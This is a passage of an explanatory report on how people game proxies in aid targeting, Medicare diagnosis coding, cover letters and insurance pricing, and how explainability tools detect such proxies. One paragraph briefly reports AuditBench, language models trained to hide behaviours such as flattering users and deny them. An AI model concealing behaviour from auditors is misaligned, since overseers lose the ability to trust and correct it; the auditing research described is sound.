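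The researchers then looked at a separate national survey of about 300,000 households, which is not used to choose who gets aid. The table shows how each added question affected what households reported about the same item.

| Added question | Average in 2016 | Effect in March 2016 | Effect in March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-screen television | 11% of households | −1.7 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |
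| SIM cards | 2.2 per household | 0.00 | −0.03 (people with phones) |
| Rooms | 6.2 per household | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Modern toilet | 67% of households | +0.5 percentage points | +1.2 percentage points |

The only statistically significant effect was a fall of about 15% in reported television ownership in 2016, and it had disappeared a year later.

To check whether families really owned fewer televisions, Banerjee and colleagues obtained a market research firm's monthly sales figures, which covered 85 to 90% of the market. Most televisions in homes in March 2016 had been bought before the 2015 census, so sales since then would have had to fall by 61% to reduce ownership by 15%. Sales were about 5% higher in provinces with the television question, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers could rule out any fall larger than about 4%. At least 96% of the drop in reported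 ownership therefore came from what people told the interviewers.

This is strong evidence because the government assigned the questions at random and the sales figures did not depend on anyone's honesty. But the sales data cover only new sets, so they would not reveal a family that sold its old television to a neighbour. The phone companies' SIM card records are much less precise, and are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a fifth. The experiment also did not measure how many people lied in the targeting census, though it found that some still hid their televisions months later in a survey that could not affect their aid.

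Banerjee and colleagues tentatively explain why people underreported only televisions. Interviewers usually walk through the house, so they can see the rooms and the toilet, but a family can hide a television under a tarpaulin. Televisions were also a rarer sign of wealth than SIM cards. When the researchers estimated a version of the formula that included the new questions, they found that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Families did not know these figures, but they could have guessed that a big television would count against them.

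### Who could change the record, and at what cost

Colombian officials handled the data and knew the formula. An official could lower the scores of thousands of families by typing in different answers, and the families did not have to hide anything or even know about it. Officials gained political support this way, and the main drawback for them was the risk of getting caught.

An Indonesian family could influence only its own answers and possessions, without knowing how much either mattered. Suppose aid is worth 100 a year and the decision lasts three years. If having no television raises the chance of aid by 12 percentage points, it is worth 0.12 × 300 = 36 to the family. Hiding a television for an afternoon takes little effort compared with that gain. But most people who can afford a television would probably value three years' use of it at more than 36. So it makes sense for the family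 to buy the television and hide it, which fits both the survey and the sales figures.

The two studies also measured different kinds of gaming. The Indonesian experiment could not detect officials who altered records, and the Colombian study could not detect families who stopped buying things such as televisions. Their results therefore don't show that Colombians are more willing to cheat, or that Indonesia's aid lists were accurate.

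Indonesia's formula was also much harder to understand than a discount for a single feature. The census covered 34 housing traits and possessions. Banerjee and colleagues report that, if families had fully understood the formula, it would have acted like a tax of about 15% on their consumption, which is large enough to expect some response. They contrast it with the window tax in England and Scotland in the 18th and 19th centuries, which used windows as a sign of wealth. That rule was simple and applied to everyone, and people could easily avoid it by boarding up their windows, as many did. They also suggest that GiveDirectly's early charity programs, which gave money to households with thatched roofs, may have distorted behavior more than a complicated formula would.

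The stove discount in Disasterland is closer to the window tax, because the investor doesn't need to guess how much a stove will save. So the Indonesian result is weak evidence that owners would ignore such a discount.

### Turning down a formal job

A family that avoids a job to stay eligible for aid may end up poorer, unlike one that hides its television. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) describes the results of a 2023 study of Indonesia's temporary cash transfers, which the government paid in 2005, 2008 and 2013 to compensate households for cuts in fuel subsidies. In the later rounds, the government ranked households with a statistical formula that included employment status and occupation.

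In the first year after the later programmes, employment fell by about 2% relative to its average, and formal employment by about 8%. Formal jobs are registered and leave a record of wages, taxes or social insurance. Recipients became less likely to move into formal jobs, but those who already had one were not significantly more likely to leave. Pritadrajati calls the effects modest and short-lived.

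The payments did not shrink when a household earned more, so taking a formal job did not reduce its aid in the current round. Pritadrajati's explanation is that households near the cutoff feared losing aid in future rounds if the government could see their income more easily. This is plausible, but the study recorded people's jobs, not their reasons for choosing them. The government also did not choose recipients at random, so the estimate depends on how similar they were to the comparison group. The money itself might have let some people wait longer for a better job. Pritadrajati counters with a review of seven randomised evaluations in six countries, which found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage adults from working. But overall employment can stay the same while people move between formal and informal jobs.

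A social assistance programme in Uruguay provides a cleaner test, because families could lose the benefit if they earned too much from registered work, the only work for which the government could check earnings. The programme selected families using a poverty score based on household traits. In *The anatomy of behavioral responses to social assistance when informal employment is high* (2021), Marcelo Bergolo and Guillermo Cruces compared families just on either side of the score's cutoff. These families should be nearly identical apart from the benefit, so a difference in their later employment is good evidence that the programme had an effect, at least for families near the cutoff.

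The study found that the programme reduced registered employment by about 8 percentage points. The Indonesian 8% is a different measure, relative to the average. More of the fall came from people working off the books than from people not working at all. The incentive came from an explicit earnings limit, and neither that limit nor the poverty score was a complex machine-learning model.

Working off the books for the same pay is gaming, because the family looks poorer on paper but has as much money as before. Turning down a better-paid job is worse, because the family really is poorer as a result. A programme meant to reduce poverty would then be paying people to stay poor, which is a perverse incentive in the strict sense. Neither study suggests that people turned down better-paid jobs on a large scale. But working off the books can also hurt workers, who may give up a pension or sick pay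 by staying unregistered even if their wage is the same.

### Diagnoses in private Medicare plans

A health insurer can influence millions of people's records, far more than a family that can change only its own. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the government pays insurers a fixed amount for each member, and pays more for members likely to need expensive care. It predicts these costs with a risk score based mainly on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. The score's weights come from a regression fitted to patients in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Recording an extra diagnosis raises the payment, whether or not the member needs more care.

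Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. This is hard to measure because private plans may attract different people. Geruso and Layton therefore tracked the average risk score of all Medicare patients in each county as private plans grew after 2006. If healthy people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average within each group changes, but the county's average does not. If insurers record more diagnoses for the same people, the county's average rises. For example, if private plans raise scores by 10% and their share of a county's patients grows from 20% to 40%, the county's average should go from 2% to 4% above what it would be if everyone were in traditional Medicare.

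This method assumes that patients did not happen to become sicker in the places where private plans were growing fastest. It measures the total effect of private coverage on scores and doesn't separate fraud from careful record-keeping. Geruso and Layton also found larger differences where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organisation. That makes sense, because doctors write the diagnoses and an insurer has more influence over doctors it employs.

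Insurers' size gives them a strong reason to invest in diagnosis coding. The average payment per member in 2026 is $16,242, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments. If payments rose in proportion to risk scores, an insurer with a million members would gain about $160 million a year from scores just 1% higher. That would pay for many staff to search medical records for missing diagnoses. An Indonesian family would gain far less from studying the aid formula.

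MedPAC estimates that differences in coding made risk scores in private plans about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare, and projects a gap of about 10% for 2026. The gap is shrinking mainly because the government phased in a new version of the formula over those three years. By law, the government must also cut the private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and it has never cut them by more. This leaves a gap of about 4% in 2026 (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which MedPAC expects to cost $22 billion out of total payments of $615 billion.

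MedPAC expects payments to private plans to exceed what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare by $76 billion, the larger figure in public debate. Most of this, $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, because private plans tend to enrol people who cost less than their risk scores predict. That would happen even if every plan recorded diagnoses as traditional Medicare does, so only the $22 billion measures the effect of coding.

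The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget estimates for Congress, reached a similar result later in 2026. CBO believes extra coding adds about 4% to costs even after the government's corrections, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026).

Insurers dispute such estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, which estimates the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC's own estimate could be too high because, as MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a conference presentation, it attributes higher scores, after adjusting for demographic differences, to coding and not to worse health. If members of private plans were sicker, some of the gap would be genuine. But CBO's review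 of earlier research suggests that these members are healthier or use less care, and Geruso and Layton's county method does not depend on MedPAC's assumption.

Some extra diagnoses are accurate. MedPAC lists both fraud and fuller documentation among the causes, and explains that doctors in traditional Medicare may leave out diagnoses that don't affect their pay. Even honest records can lead to overpayment. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients have a condition that raises their yearly costs from 10,000 to 18,000, and that doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 10 of them. Patients with the diagnosis cost 18,000 on average. The other 90 cost about 10,889 on average, because 10 of them have the condition without a record of it. The regression therefore adds about 7,111 for the diagnosis.

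Now a private plan takes on an identical group of 100 patients and correctly records all 20 cases. The formula predicts total costs of 100 × 10,889 + 20 × 7,111, or about 1,231,000. The patients actually cost 1,160,000, so the plan gets about 6% too much without any false diagnoses. The formula's weights depended on how incomplete doctors' records were in the data used to fit it. By completing the records, the plan raised the predicted costs without changing the actual costs. This counts as gaming in the broad sense, though many people would call it good medical practice.

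Unlike averages, audits can check whether a patient's medical record supports a diagnosis. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the inspector general of the US health department audited two plans and found that both had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs, which led to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. These findings are better evidence of wrong diagnoses than a statistical gap, but two plans cannot represent the whole industry because plans vary widely. MedPAC estimates that eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare levels in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans where the gap was smaller than the government's standard cut.

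### Cover letters after language models

In these cases, changing a feature remained about as hard as before, except in Colombia, where officials found it easier to produce a low score once they had the formula. In online hiring, new software made a proxy much easier to change for almost everyone at once.

A cover letter tailored to a job used to take time to write, so it could indicate that an applicant was capable and interested. It was a better indicator if good applicants found it easier to write. Suppose that half of all applicants are capable, and that 60% of them send a tailored letter, compared with 20% of the others. An employer who receives such a letter can be 75% sure that the applicant is capable. If a language model can write the letter in seconds, these shares might rise to 90% and 80%. The chance that an applicant who sends a tailored letter is capable would then be only 53%,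 compared with 50% for an applicant picked at random.

In their 2025 paper *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely each application fitted the job advertisement. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. These employers read the applications themselves instead of using a scoring formula, and they stopped giving weight to tailoring once it became easy to produce.

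Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before language models arrived, and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how workers and employers behave, and they don't measure how hiring actually changed after language models arrived.

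*Signaling in the Age of AI*, another 2025 paper, by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, gives more direct evidence of what happened to individual applicants. It uses data from the same website on who had access to a new tool that drafts cover letters and which applications used it. Cui, Dias and Ye compared how results changed for workers with and without access. They found that access made letters fit the advertisements more closely and raised the chance of a reply from the employer. Letters improved the most for workers who had previously written worse ones.

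The tool helped the workers who had it. Across the platform, however, the correlation between how well a cover letter was tailored and whether the worker got a reply fell by 51%, even though only a minority of applications used the tool. Some workers may have used other language models, which the website could not detect. Employers began to rely more on reviews of a worker's past jobs, which are harder to produce on demand. That probably favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews even if they are skilled.

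The comparison between workers with and without the tool is fairly good evidence that it helped those who had access. The correlation fell over time, however, and other changes in the market may have contributed. Both papers study short freelance jobs on a single platform, where an employer may know little about an applicant besides the bid, the letter and the reviews. An employer who interviews every candidate is less affected when letters stop being informative.

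Not all the applicants intended to deceive anyone. Some may have wanted help with their English, and a clear letter can be useful in itself. Cui, Dias and Ye found that applicants who spent longer editing the tool's drafts were more likely to get the job. Editing may have improved the letters, or more committed applicants may have edited more, in which case editing time might still indicate commitment.

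### Opaque models and the missing evidence

No study described here measures how families respond when a complex machine-learning model decides whether they get aid. Pritadrajati writes that little is known about this, and suggests two possible effects. People who cannot tell what the model looks for may find nothing worth changing, or they may become more cautious and avoid a formal job or a visible purchase in case it counts against them. Under an opaque rule, people might therefore give up several things that the model doesn't use, whereas in Disasterland only owners who knew about the discount would fit electric stoves.

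Indonesia's results offer some support for both possibilities. People hid televisions although the formula did not include them, so secrecy didn't prevent false answers. But they kept buying televisions, and the false answers stopped within a year or so. A machine-learning model might update a family's score every month from phone or payroll records, instead of every few years from a visit. As Pritadrajati points out, cheaper and more frequent reassessment could give people more reason to adjust their behavior to stay eligible. They would also have more chances to learn from experience.

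Gaming of the phone-based programme in Togo would be hard to study after the fact. Its model might have rated subscribers as poorer if they made fewer calls. But people also make fewer calls when they are short of money, so a drop in calls would not show whether someone was trying to influence the model. An experiment in Kenya came closer to measuring gaming by paying smartphone users according to how they used their phones, but the participants' livelihoods did not depend on the payments.

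Even where there is good evidence of gaming, how much it harms the people a programme should serve is often unknown. Camacho and Conover show that many Colombian scores were false, but a family that scored 46 when it should have scored 49 was not rich. The harm depends on whether such families displaced poorer ones or the programme grew to include them. The Medicare estimates of extra public spending are more precise, but some of that money pays for additional benefits for members, and MedPAC cannot tell how much members use them.

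A randomised comparison could show how much people game opaque models. A government planning to replace its regression with a machine-learning model could first introduce the new model in randomly chosen provinces, keeping benefits the same everywhere. Researchers could then compare what families reported with sales figures and employment records, as Banerjee and colleagues did for televisions. They would also need to ask families what they thought the model based its decisions on, because families can respond only to the rule they believe is in use.

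## How can one tell that a model relies on a proxy people can game?

An insurer worried about its stove discount needs to find out whether its model uses cooking fuel, whether fuel itself affects storm damage, and whether owners are already changing their stoves to pay less. These questions have to be answered separately, because a model can use a feature that does cause damage, such as a weak roof, or ignore a spurious one in its data. Owners may also buy electric stoves for reasons unrelated to insurance.

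### Changing the fuel and watching the prediction

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses fuel is to change the fuel in its input and see whether the prediction moves. A partial dependence plot does this for every home at once. Take the linear model trained on roof inspections that are wrong one time in five, which puts a weight of 448 on a reported weak roof and 159 on gas. The insurer would compute the plot as follows:

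1. Copy the table of 1,000 homes and set every home's fuel to gas, leaving the roof reports alone.
2. Run the model on the altered table. It predicts 877 for each of the 470 homes with a reported weak roof and 429 for each of the other 530.
3. Average these predictions, which gives about 640.
4. Do the same with every home set to electricity. The predictions are 718 and 270, and they average about 480.

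The gap of about 159 is the amount the model adds for a gas stove when the roof report stays the same. The insurer could have read that number off the weights, but the procedure also works for a model with no readable weights. The online chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* points out that the result is causal for the model but not necessarily for the real world. The plot therefore shows how much an owner would save by replacing the stove, but not whether doing so would prevent damage.

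Feature attribution explains a single prediction. For a gas home with a reported weak roof, the model predicts 877, which is 317 above the average of 560. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide this difference among the features. The idea is to reveal the home's features one at a time, record how much each one moves the expected prediction, and average over every possible order. For n features, the share of feature i is

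φᵢ = sum over all sets T without i of [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

where g(T) is the expected prediction when only the features in T are known, |T| is the number of features in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. If fuel comes first, setting every home to gas raises the average prediction from 560 to 640, so fuel gets 80. Adding the roof report raises it to 877, so the roof report gets 237. The other order gives the same shares because the model is linear. Fuel gets 80 rather than 159 because the comparison is with the average home, and half of all homes already use gas.

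### How correlated features distort both methods

A partial dependence plot can include homes that could not exist, such as homes with electric stoves but no mains electricity. A flexible model may predict almost anything for a combination that was absent from its training data. Molnar et al. (2020) give an example with two features that never add up to more than 1. For high values of one feature, the plot shows an average prediction above the highest prediction for any real case. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find the same flaw in methods that measure how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling its values among cases.

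Averaging only over realistic cases is one remedy, but it can mix a feature's effect with the effects of related features. The average predictions for homes that use gas and homes that use electricity differ by 240, even if the roof data are perfect and the model ignores fuel, because gas homes have weaker roofs. Accumulated local effects plots avoid much of this mixing by changing a numerical feature in small steps, each time only for cases already near that value, and adding up the changes in the prediction. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, illustrates the need for them with a partial dependence plot for height, which would include people 1.80 metres tall who weigh 10 kilograms.

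Computing Shapley values involves the same choice, because it requires an assumption about the features not yet revealed. The marginal version draws them from the whole population, as in the calculation above. The conditional version draws them from cases that resemble the one in question, so revealing that a home uses gas also raises the assumed chance of a weak roof.

Suppose the roof data are perfect and the model adds 800 for a weak roof and nothing for gas. For a gas home with a weak roof, it predicts 1,000, which is 440 above average. In the conditional version, revealing the fuel first raises the expected prediction by 120, to 680, and revealing it after the roof adds nothing. Fuel is credited with the average of these two effects, 60, although the model doesn't use it.

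| Model | Weight on gas | Fuel's share, marginal | Fuel's share, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect roof data | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| One roof report in five wrong | 159 | 80 | 92 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the marginal version. They reason that the inputs cause the model's output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so the right test is to change one input and leave the others as they were. Others defend the conditional version when the aim is to learn about the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) sums up the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data". An insurer checking for a stove discount should want the marginal version, though it too relies on predictions for unlikely homes.

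### A feature that is no longer there

Neither method can test a feature that the insurer has deleted, but the model may still give a discount for switching to an electric stove. Suppose 90% of electric homes and 10% of gas homes have high electricity use, and that electricity use gives no further information about the roof once the cooking fuel is known. A linear model with both features gives the full discount of 240 for electric cooking and none for high electricity use. If the insurer deletes cooking fuel and retrains the model, it gives a discount of 192 for high electricity use, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. Owners whose new stove takes them from low to high use still save 192 a year, but the insurer can no longer plot the effect of cooking fuel to see this. A better check would change all the inputs that a real stove swap would change, and then compare the prices.

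The insurer could also test how well the remaining features reveal the missing one. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes such a test for lenders, who are not allowed to use traits such as race or sex and worry that other features reveal them. The test finds the range of a feature's values that most strongly indicates membership of a group, since an average over all values can hide a small but revealing range. It measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the share of members whose values fall in that range by the share of non-members whose values do. If 90% of homes with electric stoves have high electricity use and 10% of other homes do, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

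Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, sets the threshold on this ratio, not on the resulting probability. A rule that flags a feature only when it makes group membership 95% likely would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. The test examines one feature at a time, so it would miss features that reveal the group only in combination. With any test, failing to find a proxy is weak evidence that none exists. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that if the models an insurer tries cannot recover a trait from the data, another model may still do so.

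GFDRR recommends several of these techniques: graphs that show how the output varies with one input while the others stay constant, lists of the data points behind a decision, and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on each other. It adds that they are useful only to a modeller who understands the data well. That seems right, because the gap of 159 looks the same whether gas stoves start fires in storms or merely belong to poorer families. Someone who knew nothing about Disasterland's kitchens could easily conclude that the stoves start fires.

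### How well do the tools expose a planted shortcut?

Researchers test explanation tools by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether the tool reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

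Researchers could often use the tools to confirm a visible signal, such as the tag, when they already knew what to look for. The tools did worse with blur, and attribution maps sometimes pointed to signals that the model did not use. In a study with 200 people, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants who had not been told about the possible shortcuts. Only one kind helped those who had been told, and only with visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in response that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts. Both findings can be right, since a statistical test may extract information that a person looking at a picture misses.

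Recent tools do well when they have something to compare a model with. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained eleven models, adding a coloured block to none of the training images for the first, 10% for the second, and so on up to 100%. As the models came to rely on the block, the paper's tool gave less importance to real objects and traits in the images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. This is good evidence that the tool's scores follow what a model uses, but an insurer normally has only one model and no clean version to compare it with.

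*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests models that combine images and text, and flags predictions that rely unusually heavily on one of them. Planting a hospital mark in medical images made the image replace text as the main influence on the prediction. At one setting, the method caught 81% of the text shortcuts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of normal cases on one dataset and 6.7% on the other. It separated shortcut cases from normal ones almost perfectly, but the test groups began with only 10 or 15 inputs each. In ordinary use, if one prediction in a hundred relied on a shortcut, a method with an 81% detection rate and a 6.7% false alarm rate would be right in only about 11% of its warnings.

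A tool that performs well when tested alone may not help the person or program using it. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and not to admit to them. Several tools that performed well alone did not help an automated investigator find these behaviours. The most effective tools used other models to write varied questions for the model under investigation, and did not look inside it.

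People have particular trouble noticing bias that works through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people loan applications with predictions from a model that was biased against women. For some participants the model used gender, and for others it used the applicant's university, which could indicate gender because some were women's colleges. Charts of each feature's influence helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, the charts made people more likely to accept the biased predictions. People recognised the indirect bias better when the researchers also told them that the model was biased and which universities were linked to women. A manager who saw "gas: +80" on a chart would similarly need to know about wealth and roofs to see the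 problem.

Explanations can also reassure people who should be worried. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Those shown the most details that were accurate but irrelevant agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and nobody fully worked out what drove the predictions. The study deliberately left out feature importance scores, so it is evidence against padding explanations but doesn't test attribution. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a set of studies with 818 non-experts, found that showing explicit attribution values helped people detect bias, though the effect was small.

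Planted shortcuts may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool's success with implanted behaviours carries over. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for natural shortcuts in a standard collection of sentence pairs, where a model must predict whether one sentence contradicts the other. The word "never" is much more common in contradictions, but that alone doesn't show that a model uses it. Their program has a language model propose such patterns and keeps those that predict the answer in two separate parts of the data. It then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the tested model's prediction shifts, it was using the pattern.

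This method confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten patterns in the data, and that its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Both models were trained on the same sentences, so a list of correlations in the data would not have shown this difference. The method can test only the patterns that one language model proposes, and it depends on another to judge whether each rewritten sentence kept its meaning.

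### Does the stove affect the damage?

Whether the model relies on a proxy people can game depends on facts about Disasterland's kitchens and roofs that no explanation of the model can supply. A sensible start is to draw a causal diagram with people who know these homes. GFDRR recommends involving residents in collecting and checking data, partly to catch potential misuses and add local context. A builder might confirm that wealth pays for both the stove and the roof, or point out that gas pipes break in storms and cause fires, which would add an arrow from fuel to damage.

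The insurer can test the diagram. If wealth is the only link between fuel and damage, gas and electric homes of equal wealth should have equal losses. A remaining gap would mean that the diagram lacks an arrow or that the measure of wealth is poor. The absence of a gap supports the diagram but doesn't prove it, because the same pattern would appear if stoves made people rich and that wealth paid for roofs. The insurer can rule out that alternative only with local knowledge.

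Comparing places is more informative if people choose their fuel for different reasons in each. Suppose the gas network in another province reaches only the rich districts, so gas homes have the stronger roofs and lose 240 less a year instead of 240 more. A stove with the same effect everywhere could not explain both gaps. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies a related check to programs that detect malicious instructions to language models. Researchers retrain the detector, leaving out one dataset at a time, and divide each feature's new weight by its old one. If leaving out one province cut the weight on gas from 240 to 60, the ratio would be 0.25, a sign that much of the weight came from conditions in that province.

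A ratio near 1 does not rule out a spurious proxy. If wealthy people choose electricity in every province, the weight on gas will be stable but still spurious. A real cause can also have an unstable weight, since a weak roof does more harm where winds are stronger.

The most direct test is to follow homes that changed fuel but not their roofs, and compare their losses with those of similar homes that kept gas. If the stove has no effect, losses in the two groups should stay similar. But owners choose when to switch, and may rewire the house or clear the gutters at the same time. Random assignment would solve this, for example if a government offered free stoves, received too many applications and drew lots. The comparison should then include every home in the draw, because leaving out those that later repaired their roofs could hide an effect of the stove, for example if savings on gas paid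 for the repairs.

Storm losses also vary widely. If their standard deviation were 3,000 a year, the insurer would need about 4,800 homes in each group to measure the stove's effect to within 120 from one year's data, and more if a single storm hit many of them. A small trial that finds no effect would therefore be weak evidence that the stove has none.

### Signs that people are already responding

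When a rule has a cutoff, a cluster of cases just on the favourable side is a warning sign of gaming, especially if it appears only after people learn the rule, as it did in Colombia. But real improvement can produce the same cluster, for example if owners strengthen their roofs just enough to earn a discount.

A price without a cutoff, like the stove discount, leaves no such pile-up, so the insurer can watch for a feature that changes faster than the thing it stands for. If the share of electric homes rises from 50% to 60% in a year while the share of weak roofs stays at 45%, the link between them is weakening. Free stoves or cheaper electricity could cause the same shift, so the insurer should also look at similar homes whose premiums don't depend on fuel. If the share of electric homes rose by only two points there, the discount probably accounts for most of the increase.

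A more specific sign is that errors are concentrated among people who recently changed a feature. Suppose 100 of the 500 gas homes switch to another fuel, 60 of those 100 have weak roofs, and the insurer keeps its original prices, which are based on fuel alone.

| Group | Homes | Average premium | Average expected loss | Shortfall per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept gas | 400 | 680 | 680 | 0 |
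| Always electric | 500 | 440 | 440 | 0 |
| Switched to electric | 100 | 440 | 680 | 240 |
| All homes | 1,000 | 536 | 560 | 24 |

Across all homes, the shortfall is only 24, or about 4% of expected losses, which an insurer might attribute to a bad year. Grouping homes by current fuel reveals a shortfall of 40 among the 600 electric ones. The full shortfall of 240 appears only if the insurer has recorded each home's previous fuel.

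By contrast, if a model had accurate roof data, owners who strengthened a weak roof would see both their predicted and actual losses fall from 1,000 to 200. But accurate predictions for people who changed a feature do not prove that the feature affects losses. A family that becomes richer may buy an electric stove and a new roof in the same year, and the insurer would then predict its losses correctly even though the roof, not the stove, reduced them. A shortfall does not reveal motives either, since a family that received a free stove would produce the same error as the investor.

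Claims may be too noisy to reveal the problem quickly. With a standard deviation of 3,000, the average loss of 100 switchers is uncertain by nearly 600 either way, far more than the 240 the insurer is looking for. Careful roof inspections would reveal it much faster. The insurer would expect about 30 weak roofs among 100 electric homes but would find about 60 among the 100 switchers, too large a difference to be chance.

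When a few organisations supply the data for many people, the decision-maker may also want to know which of them to audit. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study this for health insurers that report diagnoses. They assume that each insurer chooses the reported rate d that maximises

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

where d* is the true rate of the illness, R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. Nobody can calculate λ from the reported rate alone, because a high rate may mean sick patients. In their example, one insurer has a true rate of 5% and reports 10%, while another has a true rate of 12% and reports about 14%. An audit of the highest reported rate would pick the wrong one.

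One solution is to use patients with similar characteristics to estimate what each insurer would have reported about the other's patients, then rank insurers by the difference. In simulations with 20 insurers whose patients differed considerably, seven audits guided by one version of this method caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looked for unusual records. The advantage disappeared when the insurers' patients were alike.

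The test on real data is less persuasive. Chang and colleagues used data from 37,893 patients to rank American states by how readily providers in traditional Medicare recorded diabetes. States with more for-profit providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.29. That fits the suspicion that profit encourages gaming, but the researchers checked 104 state statistics, and about five would pass the usual test of significance by chance. The method also counts every unexplained difference as gaming, so it would wrongly flag a state whose doctors were better at finding diabetes. Chang and colleagues suggest first running such rankings alongside existing audits without acting on them.

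## How can a rule be made harder to game?

An insurer that finds customers buying electric stoves for the discount can shrink the discount, stop using cooking fuel, or base premiums on the roofs themselves. The table compares these choices for the original 1,000 homes. As before, an electric stove costs its owner 200 a year, strengthening a weak roof costs 500 a year, and the error compares each premium with the home's expected loss.

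| Pricing | Premiums | Owners who gain by switching stoves | Owners who gain by strengthening roofs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight on fuel | 680 gas, 440 electric | 500 | 0 | 144,000 until owners switch |
| Less weight on fuel | 655 gas, 465 electric | 0 | 0 | 144,625 |
| No weight on fuel | 560 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 158,400 |
| Accurate roof inspections | 1,000 weak, 200 strong | 0 | 450 | 0 |

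### Measuring the roof

If premiums depend on accurate inspections, the owner of a weak roof can spend 500 a year on roof work to save 800. All 450 such owners would do the work, for a net gain of 300 each, or 135,000 a year in total. Spread over all 1,000 homes, inspection is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 135 per home a year. An inspection that stays valid for four years would be worthwhile at 400 (100 a year) but not at 600 (150 a year), even though it would make the predictions perfect.

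Owners who repair their roofs would lose money, and the savings would go to owners whose roofs are already strong. Someone with a gas stove and a weak roof used to pay 680 and would now pay 700, of which 200 is the premium and 500 is for the roof. With an electric stove, the same owner's costs would rise from 440 to 700. The 550 owners with strong roofs would save 240 or 480 each. Of the 450 owners who would lose money, 350 are poor. The winners would gain a total of 180,000 a year and the losers would lose 45,000, so a subsidy for roof repairs could leave everyone better off if inspections are cheap enough.

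Crop insurers have faced a similar choice about what to base payouts on. Weather index insurance pays farmers according to rainfall or other weather measurements, which is cheaper than assessing every farm. But farmers can lose a crop and get nothing if the weather station doesn't record the conditions on their land (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2026). Researchers have evaluated picture-based insurance as an alternative, which uses smartphone photographs of the fields to verify damage.

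Photographs measure crop loss more directly than rainfall does, but they may be easier to game. A farmer can't change the rainfall at a weather station, but could photograph a neighbour's ruined field or neglect an insured crop. Roof inspections have the same weakness if owners can hide rust from the inspector. Replacing a proxy with a more direct measurement helps only if the new measurement is harder to fake, or if most of what people do to change it is useful.

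### Giving the proxy less weight

The insurer can also keep using cooking fuel but narrow the gap between the premiums from 240 to 190. Nobody would then pay 200 a year for a stove to save 190. Premiums of 655 for gas homes and 465 for electric homes would still cover losses, since 500 × 655 + 500 × 465 = 560,000. On average, gas homes would pay 25 too little and electric homes 25 too much, which adds 25² = 625 to the average squared error. Using fuel had reduced that error by 14,400, so the insurer would lose only about 4% of the reduction.

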